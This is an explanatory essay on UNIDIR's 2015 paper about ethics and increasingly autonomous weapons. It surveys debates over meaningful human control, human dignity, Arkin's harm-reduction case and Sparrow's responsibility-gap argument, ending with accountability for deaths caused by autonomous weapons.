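# UNIDIR's 2015 Paper on Ethics, Social Values and Autonomous Weapons

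## What the paper is and what it argues

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is an autonomous institute within the UN, based in Geneva and funded by voluntary contributions from governments and foundations. It has connected researchers and diplomats since 1980. In March 2015 it published *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies: Considering Ethics and Social Values*, a short paper on the ethics of weapons that can find and attack targets by themselves. The paper argues that ethics is close to the core of the policy debate on these weapons, and that legal and technical discussion will not necessarily produce the wisdom that sound policy needs.

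An autonomous weapon system usually means a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, used almost the same words in his 2013 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*. States have never agreed on a definition. The International Committee of the Red Cross noted this in its summary of a March 2014 meeting with 21 states (ICRC 2014), and researchers were still proposing frameworks for a definition in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

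UNIDIR wrote the paper for diplomats. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of arms, such as mines. The official CCW term is lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The first meeting of experts ran from 13 to 16 May 2014 and the second from 13 to 17 April 2015. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016), a coalition that wants a ban, counted 87 states at the first and 90 at the second. UNIDIR's *Publications* page dates the ethics paper to 30 March 2015, two weeks before the second meeting opened.

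### A project for undecided governments

UNIDIR had started work on the subject in 2013, when, in its view, governments did not yet know what they needed to know. Some people were calling for a ban on "killer robots", and others for a moratorium, self-regulation by each state, or waiting to see. Many states wanted to understand the issue before choosing. The institute planned an initial 18-month project and held a three-day meeting of experts in March 2014.

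Heyns was one of them, as were Patrick Lin, a philosopher who writes on the ethics of technology, Richard Moyes of the British organisation Article 36, and Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist. Other members came from humanitarian law, defence and military strategy. Their meeting led to UNIDIR's *Framing Discussions on the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), which the institute released on 2 May, eleven days before the first CCW meeting. A paper on human control followed in November 2014, then the ethics paper. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment* (2015) followed in August 2015, and the institute counts it as the fourth in the series, which makes the ethics paper the third. The first two papers run to eleven and nine pages.

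UNIDIR lists two of its own programmes, Security and Technology and Conventional Arms and Ammunition, as the author of the ethics paper. The experts' names are attached to the 2014 work, and it would be a mistake to read the known opinions of Heyns or Lin into the ethics paper. Heyns had already suggested to the Human Rights Council that deploying such robots might be unacceptable. At the chairman's invitation, Lin addressed the April 2015 CCW meeting on whether the weapons violate a right to life. When he adapted his testimony for Defense One (2015), he said he spoke for himself and not for UNIDIR.

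### Autonomy belongs to functions

The ethics paper continues a discussion that UNIDIR had framed in a paper the year before. People often picture autonomy as a line that runs from remote control, through automatic machines, to full autonomy. In the framing paper, UNIDIR found this picture clear only at the low end, where a human makes every decision. Further along, one has to ask "Autonomous in relation to what function?" For example, a vehicle may steer itself across country while a soldier chooses each target, and its operators may be able to switch the self-steering off. UNIDIR therefore treated autonomy as a characteristic of particular functions and advised states to work out which functions worry them. Self-navigation worries few people, target selection worries more, and some are most concerned about the decision to fire.

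Even for one function the degree of autonomy varies with other things. Drawing on unpublished work by Hammond, UNIDIR listed seven:

- whether the system sets its own goals and plans or takes them from outside
- how predictable its actions are
- how often and how precisely it communicates with people
- how deeply it can reason
- how good its sensors are, and how well it combines what they detect
- where it may operate
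- what actions are open to it at all

UNIDIR illustrated the point with weapons that armed forces already had. The US Navy has used the Phalanx gun, which shoots down missiles aimed at ships, since 1980. Related systems intercept rockets and mortar shells, and Israel's Iron Dome defends against attack from the air. By UNIDIR's account, these systems operate with extremely limited or no real-time human control, yet they had caused little debate in more than thirty years. The institute attributed this to a combination of circumstances: the systems shoot at objects, they are defensive, and they work in uncluttered surroundings. People would probably judge a similar degree of autonomy very differently in a weapon used in a city, among civilians, their houses and legitimate military targets.

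This is good evidence that people don't object to autonomy as such, but weaker evidence of what they do object to, because moving these weapons to a city changes several things at once. Bystanders are present, people may become targets, and the weapons may be used for attack rather than defence. Iron Dome complicates the comparison because it protects towns, and only the sky where it meets the incoming rocket is empty. Thirty years without much public objection also doesn't prove that the public accepts these weapons, since few people may have heard of them. UNIDIR seems to have recognised this problem, because in its next paper it proposed to study why such systems had not raised widespread concern before.

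The next paper, UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), dealt with "meaningful human control", the phrase that had become the most popular answer to the problem. Moyes's organisation, Article 36, coined it to mean that people should keep meaningful control over each individual attack. Others used the phrase without specifying individual attacks, so it could refer to attacks, whole weapon systems or their critical functions. People also disagree about what counts as control. Some think an operator must watch the system and make every critical decision, above all the decision to attack, while others think it is enough that engineers have designed the weapon to behave reliably and predictably, even if nobody approves each target. As an example of control that is not meaningful, Article 36 described an operator who presses the fire button every time a light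 comes on and has no other information.

UNIDIR did not settle on a definition and doubted that one was needed, since humanitarian law has long used undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering". It valued the idea as a way to discuss these weapons that left room for ethics, which discussions of technology and law tended to push aside. It concluded that any attempt to deal with the weapons would have to be "primarily a social and political process". The ethics paper, published four months later, reads as a defence of that conclusion.

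### Ethics close to the core

UNIDIR begins its summary of the 2015 paper by complaining that discussion of autonomous weapons mostly concerned their technical side, the missions they might perform and whether they were legal. It says that ethical and social issues both "arise from—and underlie" that discussion. The first claim is easy to accept, since a new kind of weapon raises new moral questions, but a diplomat could agree and still leave those questions until last. If ethics also underlies the technical and legal discussion, the questions can't wait, because engineers and lawyers are relying on moral judgements from the start, whether or not they notice.

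UNIDIR's other work offers a fair amount of support for this stronger claim, even on definitions, which look like a technical matter. In a 2017 primer, which UNIDIR (2023) summarises in a list of its publications, the institute observed that the definition a person prefers depends on what that person is concerned about. Someone who fears accidents will draw the boundary in a different place from someone who fears the loss of human judgement.

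Reliability is a similar case. No machine works perfectly every time. Engineers can, at least in theory, measure how often a weapon would act within the law, but that measurement does not determine how often is enough, or whether a machine should meet the same standard as soldiers or a higher one. UNIDIR's paper on human control gives a harsher example, a targeting program that classes every male between 15 and 45 as a combatant. A programmer has to choose some measurable stand-in for "combatant", and that choice determines whom the weapon may kill.

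The 2015 paper argues that legal and technical discussions may yield information about where the technology is heading, how it may be used and what rules might apply. But they will not necessarily yield the "insights, wisdom and prudence" that policy needs to serve national and international interests. UNIDIR does not say that legal analysis is mistaken or that moral reflection would lead to a ban, so a government could accept the whole argument and still buy autonomous weapons.

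Some states and lawyers would still object that international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, already contains the ethics. On their view, its drafters weighed humanity against military need, so states should ask whether a new weapon can obey the existing rules and leave settled questions closed. UNIDIR had acknowledged the advantages of this position in the human-control paper: the rules are known, states have accepted them, and compliance can be tested. It answered that the law is a bargain states struck at a particular time. Relying on it alone assumes that they had by then foreseen every moral question, including any new ones that a machine able to choose its own targets might raise.

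That answer seems right, but it shows only that a new moral question could exist. Those who trust the law can fairly ask what the new question is, and the paper's case depends on whether there is a good reply. Much of the literature on human dignity is an attempt to give one.

UNIDIR also took "ethics" in a broad sense that includes social and cultural values. This fits its framing paper, which had described moral codes and cultural beliefs about technology as entangled with law and strategy. People who grow used to self-driving machines at home, for example, may come to trust them elsewhere. UNIDIR also thought that arguments about future robots served as a proxy for older discomforts, such as unease about the use of armed drones in Pakistan and Yemen. The broad sense lets a delegation voice an objection that its public feels strongly but that no moral theory quite captures. However, it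 also makes it easy to confuse what a society will accept with what it ought to accept. A society's values are facts about that society, and they differ from place to place. A public's trust in machines is a reason to expect it to accept autonomous weapons, but doesn't settle whether it should.

### "Can we use it?" and "should we use it?"

The source for the paper's best-known lines is a later summary, *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), which quotes the paper as distinguishing whether a weapon is legally acceptable ("can we use it?") from whether it is morally acceptable ("should we use it?"). Here "can" refers to legal permission, not ability.

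A year earlier UNIDIR had asked a similar question: if a weapon system were able to do a certain thing, "would we WANT it to do so?" This question starts from technical ability, so nobody has to predict when the ability will arrive, which experts in 2014 could not agree on. "Want" is also broader than "should", because it covers reasons that are not especially moral. For example, UNIDIR reported in the framing paper that some military strategists saw no need to hand attack decisions to machines, as modern armies were moving such decisions up to higher levels of command, where leaders could weigh the political consequences. Together, the two papers give a government three questions to answer about a weapon: what it can do, whether the law allows it, and whether to have it even if it is legal.

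A weapon might pass the legal test and still fail the moral one. Suppose two regular armies are fighting in a desert with no civilians, and one sends in a small armed vehicle that hunts enemy soldiers by itself. Long testing has shown that it recognises and spares the wounded and the surrendering, fires ordinary ammunition, and shuts down at the edge of the zone. The law requires an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions. With no civilians present, the vehicle meets these requirements. Government lawyers could well approve it in the review of new weapons required by Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (after which the British organisation is named), unless they thought the Martens Clause, which appeals to humanity and public conscience, prohibited it.

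A defence minister might still reject the weapon, partly because its use could spread. UNIDIR had recorded the worry that such weapons would enter service in empty places and gradually move into crowded ones, perhaps without a new review. It added that soldiers in battle tend to tamper with equipment to get round its safety features. The minister has to decide now whether to introduce the weapon. A strict lawyer will answer that misuse in a city would be illegal and that the law can deal with it when it happens, but this offers little reassurance to a minister who expects it to happen anyway.

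The other reason concerns the killing itself. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who took part in a UNIDIR meeting on human control in May 2014, argues in *Robots and respect* that using autonomous weapons fails to show respect for the enemy's humanity. He concedes that the strongest version of his argument requires us to regard the robot as the one doing the killing. If the robot is only a tool of the people who sent it, what respect requires is largely a matter of convention.

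The distinction holds, but the example had to assume a nearly flawless machine, and real reviewers can't be sure they have one. They would first encounter much of the moral unease about autonomous weapons as a legal doubt about whether the machine can tell a surrendering man from a fighting one. In most actual cases, the legal and moral questions will be hard to separate.

### Informing without recommending

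UNIDIR offered no policy. *Considering the Drivers for the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2015), the notice for an event at the UN's Geneva headquarters that November, describes the project's aim as giving policy-makers insights and concepts to think with rather than specific recommendations. This is prudent for an institute that depends on government money and talks to every side. It is also useful, because a delegate who wants a ban and one who wants none can both take up the pair of questions without conceding anything. Ideas from the series also spread. Less than two weeks after the human-control paper came out, CNAS (2014), a Washington think tank, was passing on that paper's comparison of approaches to American readers.

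The paper is not entirely neutral, because placing ethics near the core of the debate conflicts with the view that compliance with existing law is enough. There is little sign that it changed the talks. The April 2015 meeting did discuss ethics, but the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) lists it among that meeting's "overarching issues", after the technical and legal ones, and the paper was only two weeks old, so it is very unlikely to have shaped the programme. Three years later, the ICRC (2018) wrote that ethical questions had often appeared "something of an afterthought" in these discussions.

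Spazian and colleagues report that UNIDIR saw that autonomous weapons had serious implications for security, the protection of civilians and human dignity, but also saw a possible "moral obligation" to use a weapon that reduces overall harm. A paper of this kind does not weigh these considerations against each other, and they write only that questions persist about how to do so.

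## Human dignity and the duty to reduce harm

Human dignity and the possible duty to use a weapon that reduces harm, two of the considerations that UNIDIR did not weigh, can conflict. In the summary by Spazian and colleagues, the duty arises "in other contexts". If those contexts were separate from the ones where dignity is at stake, a government could honour both. The two conflict when a weapon kills fewer people than soldiers would but still wrongs the people it kills. Whether such a weapon is possible depends on an argument that Heyns put to the Human Rights Council in 2013.

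### Heyns's argument

Human dignity here means the worth each person has as a person, which forbids treating anyone as a mere object. In outline, the argument runs:

1. Nobody may kill a person unless a human being has deliberated about the killing and taken responsibility for it.
2. A machine cannot deliberate in this sense.
3. So people who leave the decision to a machine treat its target as an object to be removed, even if the target is an enemy soldier whom the law allows them to kill.

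Heyns asked whether it would be wrong to let robots decide whom to kill even if they obeyed humanitarian law and saved lives on average. If it would be, he wrote, "no other consideration can justify" deploying them.

He based the first premise on existing practice. Machines may act as line umpires in sport, but courts don't let them decide cases, and legal systems are reluctant to try people in their absence, because grave decisions call for contact between persons. He supported the second by writing that machines lack "morality and mortality". For the third, he borrowed Sparrow's point that such weapons treat people like vermin, and likened the weapons to a mechanised pesticide.

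His later work counted more people as wronged. In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019), the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey reports his view that the target loses any chance of appealing to an enemy's humanity, and the people in whose name the machine kills lose the chance to make a moral decision. Speakers at a conference in Vienna made a similar point about users and targets, according to Computer Weekly's *Autonomous weapons reduce moral agency and devalue human life* (2024).

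### Soldiers, bullets and dogs

At the CCW meeting of April 2015, Patrick Lin asked whether respect for the enemy is a real requirement or "just a romantic notion" (Lin, 2015, *The right to life and the Martens Clause*). He argued that very few soldiers think about the worth of the person they are targeting. At most they check that the target is legal, and many act out of hate or anger. He also gave the critics' reply that a soldier could at least act for the right reasons, whereas a robot can't act for any reason.

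Heyns gave different answers about how much deliberation the first premise requires. In 2013 he objected that delegation rules out a moment of deliberation "in those cases where it may be feasible". By 2016, in a passage quoted in the philosopher Daniel Lim's *Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2019), he wanted a human being to "decide afresh" every time anyone uses force against a person. Under this stricter version, much of what infantry do in a firefight and nearly everything artillery does would be wrong. The weaker 2013 version survives Lin's objection. A soldier who comes upon an exhausted enemy washing his shirt may decide not to shoot, although the law permits it, and an army that sends a machine instead has removed that possibility.

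But it is a weak basis for an absolute rule if soldiers rarely take the chance. Lim adds that feeling can make killing worse. He cites an American helicopter gunner in Iraq who killed eleven unarmed people in July 2007 after mistaking a journalist's camera for a gun. According to one psychologist, the gunner's feelings at the time made a neutral object look threatening.

Lin next objected that nobody asks a bullet or a guided missile to be respectful, and that armies use dogs, which he thought came closer to human cognition than machines did. The bullet is a poor comparison because a person has chosen the target before it is fired. The dog is a better one because its handler doesn't control everything it does after release. Both examples suggest that the second premise should address whether any human being reflected on killing this person, which has little to do with the weapon's inner life.

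Lin suggested that the reflection could take place during design and deployment, among the programmers, the commanders and the politicians who authorise the fighting, though he admitted that this would be hard to enforce. There is also a difficulty of principle, because designers can decide that a machine may attack anyone carrying a rifle inside a certain zone, but they can't consider the particular man who walks into it next month. Sparrow points out in *Robots and respect* that an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away doesn't know who is there either. The two cases still differ, since the officer chooses a place and a time while a commander who releases an autonomous weapon chooses a description of the people it may kill, but the difference is smaller than the phrase "a machine decides" suggests.

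### The German aircraft ruling

Lin's main legal example came from Germany, whose constitution opens by declaring human dignity inviolable. A 2005 law authorised the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked airliner that seemed about to hit a building, killing the passengers to try to save a larger number of people on the ground. The courts struck the law down in 2006. According to Lin, one of the most important reasons was that it treated the passengers as parts of the aircraft and as numbers in a sum. He thought a similar complaint could perhaps apply to autonomous weapons, since a computer registers people only as objects coded as targets or non-targets or, worse, as ones and zeros. In a 2014 statement at the CCW that Lin quotes, German diplomats had similarly said that even in war, human beings must not become "simple objects of machine action".

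The parallel holds in one important respect, because the court did not treat the number of lives saved as decisive. It therefore isn't odd to think that a state may not save lives in certain ways. The cases are most alike when a weapon has to calculate how many bystanders an attack may kill, because innocent people then become figures in the calculation.

The comparison fails on other points. Lin himself noted that the German law would have sacrificed innocent passengers, whereas autonomous weapons would be used against enemy soldiers, who are lawful targets. The comparison also fails for a reason he didn't give. Under the law, humans would have given the order and fired the missile, perhaps after agonised reflection, yet the law still violated dignity because of its grounds for killing. So the case shows that deliberation isn't enough to make a killing respectful, but it doesn't show that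 deliberation is necessary, as Heyns's argument requires.

The ruling's reasoning is also too broad to apply to war. Humanitarian law lets an attacker knowingly kill civilians if the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage, which is close to the weighing that the German judges rejected. A delegate who applied their reasoning to war would have to condemn much lawful bombing as well as autonomous weapons.

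### Landmines

Heyns wrote that the objection to giving machines power over life and death was "among the reasons landmines were banned". If so, many states have already accepted the dignity argument once. A mine does have that power, since it kills whoever steps on it and the soldier who buried it never considered the victim.

But Lin gives a more familiar reason for the ban, which is that anti-personnel mines are indiscriminate and kill or maim many children. A hypothetical mine that explodes only under enemy soldiers and deactivates after a week would separate the two reasons. Anyone who would still ban it finds some force in the dignity argument, while people who would allow it were probably thinking of the children. We can't tell from the actual treaty which reason moved governments, because both apply to real mines.

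Sparrow uses the comparison in the other direction. In *Robots and respect* he observes that when someone lays a mine, its victim is undetermined as well as unknown. If the person who lays a mine can still stand in a relationship of respect to its victim, it's hard to see why a commander who launches a robot could not. He concedes that the likeness might instead make people more uneasy about mines. Readers will therefore tend to judge the mine as they judge the robot, so the comparison doesn't give either side much independent support. But the comparison does make it difficult to claim that autonomous weapons are wrong in some wholly new way.

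### Arkin's case for the machine

The duty to reduce harm has its best-known advocate in Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. His argument is consequentialist, which means that it judges a weapon by its results, whereas the dignity argument is deontological and judges by duties and by how people act. In a collection from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2017), he gave six reasons why robots may one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers:

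- They need not protect themselves, so they can hold fire when a target is uncertain.
- They may have better sensors.
- They feel no fear or anger.
- They can avoid "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress bend new information to fit what they expect. Some believe this contributed to the American warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.
- They can combine information from many sources faster than a person can.
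- They could watch the soldiers beside them and report violations, which might deter some.

Arkin also built a prototype of the "ethical governor", software that checks a robot's attacks against two kinds of rule. It blocks any attack that would break prohibitions drawn from humanitarian law and the rules of engagement. It then permits an attack only if a human commander has given the robot an obligation to attack.

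In his 2013 report, Heyns took this side of the debate seriously, noting that robots don't rape and that a robot, unlike a frightened soldier, can wait for an unknown person to shoot first. He also recorded the view that if machines could be made to comply with the law better than people, there might be an obligation to use them, just as some human rights groups had argued for "smart" bombs over cruder ones. This is much the same idea as the possible "moral obligation" in UNIDIR's paper.

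The advantages Arkin describes are predictions, however, and they depend on other people's choices. A machine without anger is only as restrained as its programming, and a government that wanted a massacre could use machines that never refuse an order. A commander short of robots may not let them wait for the enemy to shoot first. Heyns warned that even if each war killed fewer people, total deaths could rise, because leaders who risk no soldiers of their own may fight more readily. Good evidence will also be hard to get. Spazian and colleagues report from UNIDIR's later work that testing cannot necessarily cover everything a complex system may meet in a complex environment. Arkin wrote in 2017 that ethical software was in the early stages of basic research and might be used in battle in a decade or two.

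Most of the six advantages don't require the machine to decide whether to attack. Better sensors can inform a human commander, as Sharkey observes. An army can sacrifice a remote-controlled vehicle as readily as an autonomous one, and a robot can report war crimes without being armed. Autonomy mainly adds speed, decisions unaffected by fear or anger, and the ability to continue when the radio link fails. In many situations the duty to reduce harm would favour a machine that advises a person who can reject its advice, which would also satisfy much of the dignity argument.

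Some cases would remain, and Sparrow's objection to Arkin's standard applies to them. Arkin asks only that robots do better than soldiers. But *Robots and respect* argues that a soldier who wrongfully kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse himself by pointing out that others kill three. We expect soldiers never to target civilians, since any soldier could comply.

That argument is convincing for the soldier but less so for his commander. A commander who must choose between a platoon that will probably kill three civilians and a machine that will probably kill two has no perfect option, unless he calls off the attack. One doesn't have to be a consequentialist to care about the difference. Brehm (2019) points out in *Targeting people*, a policy note for the organisation Article 36, that the law already requires attackers to choose their weapons to avoid or at least minimise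 civilian harm.

One writer reported that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to the Pakistani army's far more destructive operations. Sparrow replies that such consent is close to coerced, because outsiders have told people to choose between two threats to their lives. He is right that a forced choice doesn't give anyone permission, but it is still decent evidence of which threat is worse, and that is enough for the harm-reduction argument.

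### Why better results are not an answer

The dignity objection to autonomous weapons concerns how people are chosen to be killed, and a weapon could halve the deaths in a war without changing that. Suppose, similarly, that a court replaced its judges with software that convicted fewer innocent people. The lower error rate would be a good reason to use the software, but it would not address the complaint of a defendant who wanted a human being to hear him.

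In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), Heyns argued that the rights to life and dignity rule out full autonomy even if machines were clearly better than humans at targeting and could save many lives.

The argument doesn't support this strong a conclusion. Even if good results can't cancel a wrong in the process, the lives lost without the better weapon still count. The civilians it would have spared have dignity too, and most of them never chose to be near the fighting. An absolute ban could require some of them to die so that a person, rather than a machine, decides to kill an enemy soldier. Heyns's three premises, if true, show that autonomous killing wrongs its target, but not how serious the wrong is. Someone could accept all three and still think that the wrong is outweighed when enough lives are at stake.

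### Respect as a convention

Sparrow tries to define the wrong more exactly. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that whatever we do to another person intentionally must be aimed at him "as a subject", even in war. A soldier who asks whether the person ahead is a combatant already treats that person as someone who might have a right not to be shot. *Robots and respect* argues that this relationship between persons is missing when a robot chooses the target.

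If the robot is only a tool, the relationship is between the commander and the people killed, and Sparrow has to rely on convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead man no suffering, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt. Societies differ about what counts as mutilation, but the duty to respect the dead is more fundamental than any local custom. Similarly, if most people regard death by robot as treatment fit for vermin, a commander who sends one expresses contempt, whatever he privately feels. This is true even if a pilot might have fired the same missile, because the commander's chosen means of killing is the whole robot.

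The comparison with corpses explains very well why people's revulsion is so strong, but it is less good at justifying a ban. Leaving a corpse alone takes almost no sacrifice, so even a modest duty of respect can require it. Giving up a weapon that spares civilians might lead to more deaths, and then a duty that rests on shared attitudes looks weak beside the direct claims of the people at risk. Attitudes also change. If the public grew used to armed robots, the contempt would fade, and so would this version of the objection. Sparrow admits that his case is weaker than critics of the weapons might prefer, but he thinks it is strong enough to support a treaty, and he notes that people also once disputed whether chemical weapons were evil.

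### Should dignity carry the case?

Amanda Sharkey wants autonomous weapons banned and agrees that they offend against human dignity, but she is unsure whether they do so in a way that other weapons don't. She finds three possible answers: that all war violates dignity, that any weapon causing extreme suffering or humiliation does, or that autonomous weapons are special because they can't understand the value of the life they take.

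Several philosophers think the dignity argument fails. Dieter Birnbacher argues that victims have no reason to care whether the thing that kills them understands the value of life, since a bomb from a crewed aircraft is no less terrible. Lim also rejects the argument but thinks Birnbacher dismisses it too quickly, because a person can suffer an indignity without feeling it. In the film *The Truman Show*, for example, a man is humiliated even though he lives happily without knowing that his whole life is a television programme.

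Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, examined the meaning of dignity in a 2018 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog. She argued that if dignity rests on our capacity to govern our own choices, as in the Kantian tradition, then every weapon that kills us destroys that capacity. If dignity means high rank, being killed by a lesser thing might well be an insult, but so would death from a virus. Her second argument is weaker than it looks because nobody sends the virus, whereas a commander who sends a robot does something to another person, and that act can express contempt. Her first is harder to answer. Opponents of autonomous weapons have to explain what is objectionable about the way the machines select people, and appealing to dignity doesn't explain it.

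After scientists threatened to boycott the South Korean university KAIST over suspected weapons research, its president promised that it would do no research "counter to human dignity". Sharkey cites this promise as an example of how vague the term can be, since it might have ruled out all military work, only weapons without meaningful human control, or something in between. She concludes that opponents of autonomous weapons should combine dignity with arguments about law, global security and technical ability, and she finds arguments about the limits of present and foreseeable machines most persuasive.

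*Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons Put Human Dignity First* recommends the reverse, partly because a campaign based on harm to civilians implies that using the same weapons against soldiers is acceptable. Another reason to hesitate over Sharkey's ranking is that arguments based on what machines can't do weaken as machines improve, and they have improved quickly since she wrote. Although the dignity argument is vaguer, and its proponents have not yet shown that dignity should outweigh many lives, it doesn't depend on machines' limitations.

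## Accountability for deaths caused by a machine

Heyns gave the Human Rights Council another reason to doubt that states should deploy these weapons, writing that perhaps nobody could devise an adequate system of legal accountability for them.

UNIDIR's abstract of its ethics paper doesn't mention accountability for deaths caused by a machine. Spazian and colleagues quote the paper as listing "the responsible use of force" among the things autonomous weapons affect, but they do so under the topic of ethics. Their findings on accountability all come from other UNIDIR studies, published between 2016 and 2021.

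People use "responsible" in several senses. A storm can be causally responsible for a death. Legal responsibility means that the law imposes consequences, either by convicting a person of a crime or by making a state or company pay. A person is morally responsible if he deserves blame or praise. Suppose a driver's brakes fail without warning and he kills a pedestrian. He caused the death and his insurer may have to pay, but he is not guilty of a crime or morally to blame. He may still have to explain what happened. *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* defines accountability as this obligation to explain one's action to a forum.

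A responsibility gap arises when a weapon causes a wrongful death for which nobody can fairly be held morally or legally responsible. According to *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, Andreas Matthias first used the term about autonomous machines in 2004, and Sparrow applied it to weapons in 2007.

### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are plainly trying to surrender. It has not malfunctioned or misread its orders. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom we should try instead. His argument runs:

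1. An army fights justly only if there is someone we can fairly hold responsible for the deaths it causes, especially those of civilians.
2. We can't fairly blame the programmers, unless they were negligent.
3. We can't fairly blame the commander, whose orders did not determine what the machine did.
4. We can't blame the machine, because nobody can punish it.
5. So it is wrong to use such machines in war.

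Sparrow defends the opening premise partly on the grounds of respect for the enemy, and adds that grieving families are entitled to know who killed their relative and why. The premise also has a practical basis, since courts can't punish war crimes if they can't identify the culprits, and armies would behave worse if those crimes went unpunished. Sparrow accepts that in some accidents nobody is at fault, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame.

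The programmers may have warned the army that the machine sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army took on the risk by using it. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for these choices to blaming parents for what their adult children do.

Armies usually say the commander is responsible. An officer who orders an artillery barrage knows that some shells may land off target, and he is responsible for those too. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But he thinks that if a machine really chooses its own targets, it is unfair to blame an officer for choices he did not control.

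Sparrow holds that a machine can't be punished, because punishment has to cause suffering, and of a kind that would leave us feeling we had wronged the offender if it turned out to be innocent. Scrapping a robot doesn't do this. If a robot could suffer in this way, its destruction in battle would matter as much as a soldier's death, so there would be little point in sending it to spare soldiers. Few people dispute that machines can't be held accountable. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2022) calls it undisputed that humans must keep responsibility for this reason.

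The step about the commander is more doubtful. Sparrow supports it by comparing robots to child soldiers, who act too independently for adults to control but are too young to blame. Yet most people blame the adults who arm children and send them to fight, and blame them more when the children kill civilians. Sparrow could reply that these adults are guilty of using children, not of each killing. Even so, someone who releases an agent he knows he can't control deserves considerable blame. Sparrow concludes only that the weapons are unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

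His argument also concerns machines with something like beliefs and values of their own. He thought the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. Much simpler machines can also raise the problem of accountability.

### A drone over a valley

Suppose that at six in the morning a commander launches a drone that attacks armoured vehicles, which it recognises by a signature of shape, heat and engine noise. She limits it to 20 square kilometres of valley for six hours. Scouts have told her that an enemy column is coming and that no civilians are on the roads. At ten, a family fleeing a nearby village drives into the valley on a tracked farm tractor, pulling a metal trailer. The tractor matches the signature, and the drone destroys it, killing five people.

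The commander chose to attack and chose the weapon, the area and the hours, but not which vehicle the drone would hit, exactly where and when it would hit, or who would be inside. ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) treats this as the key difference between an autonomous weapon and a remote-controlled one, whose user picks out a specific vehicle at a specific street corner at that moment.

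She had some control over how much she left open. Richard Moyes told a meeting recorded in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) that in any given environment, a larger area and a longer period mean less control, because people come and go and information becomes outdated. By ten o'clock the scouts' report was at least four hours old. If she had limited the drone to half an hour, the family would have lived. This suggests that a commander is responsible for how much she permits a weapon to do, even if she can't foresee what will happen within those limits. Otherwise, an officer who released a weapon over a larger area for a longer time would have a better excuse, because she would know less about what could happen.

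Who else might answer for the deaths depends on what went wrong:

| What went wrong | Who might answer |
|---|---|
| The commander suspected that families used the road and launched anyway | The commander |
| The scouts saw refugees and did not report them | The scouts and their officers |
| Engineers knew that the drone confused tractors with tanks and hid the test results | The engineers and the manufacturer |
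| Officials approved the drone for empty desert, and the army sent it to farmland | Whoever extended its use |
| An operator watching the video had time to stop the attack and did nothing | The operator |
| Everyone took reasonable care, and the tractor happened to match | Perhaps only the state |

*The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* separates easy cases, in which someone uses the weapon as a tool for a crime, from hard cases, in which no human acted intentionally or carelessly. Only the last row of the table is a hard case, so for a weapon this simple the gap is narrower than Sparrow's argument implies. But investigators may struggle to tell which row a death belongs in, especially if the army keeps its test results and intelligence secret.

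### Naming someone in advance

At the April 2015 CCW meeting, Lin asked whether states could close the accountability gap by simply assigning a responsible party in advance. He thought this might be unfair to that party, but that it would at least give victims someone from whom to demand a remedy.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. They propose that a person of sufficiently high standing accept "blank check" responsibility in advance, since holding a volunteer responsible would be fairer. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, instead relies on the military chain of command, which already spreads responsibility over several ranks.

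Whether someone can volunteer to take responsibility for a death depends on the kind of responsibility. One person can agree to pay another's debts, and a minister can promise to explain every death to parliament and resign if there are too many. But agreeing to be guilty of a killing doesn't make someone guilty, just as an innocent man can't satisfy justice by serving a murderer's sentence. Assigning responsibility in advance can secure compensation and an explanation, but it doesn't satisfy Sparrow's premise if that premise requires someone who deserves the blame.

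### The commander and the courts

Some soldiers deny that autonomous weapons create a gap in accountability. At the CCW in November 2017, Lieutenant Colonel Alan Brown of the British defence ministry argued that states could create one only by changing the law. He said that armies already hold people accountable when they misuse equipment or make bad decisions, and that the commander would be responsible for the use of autonomous weapons. *Losing control* (Acheson, 2017) records that an American officer, Christopher Korpela, agreed about the commander. Another speaker, the KAIST roboticist David Shim, named designers and operators as well, and the law professor Xavier Oberson said that prosecutors would have to define a "chain of liability" running from production to use.

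Brown's answer deals well with misuse and bad choices, but the hard case involves neither. A duty to obey the law doesn't make a commander guilty whenever something goes wrong. The lawyer Marta Bo explains in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) that a court can convict someone of launching an unlawful attack only if he acted with some form of intent or knowledge. Commanders can also be liable for their subordinates' crimes if they failed to prevent them. Alessandra Spadaro finds that this doctrine has limits for autonomous weapons but still helps establish what a superior has a duty to supervise.

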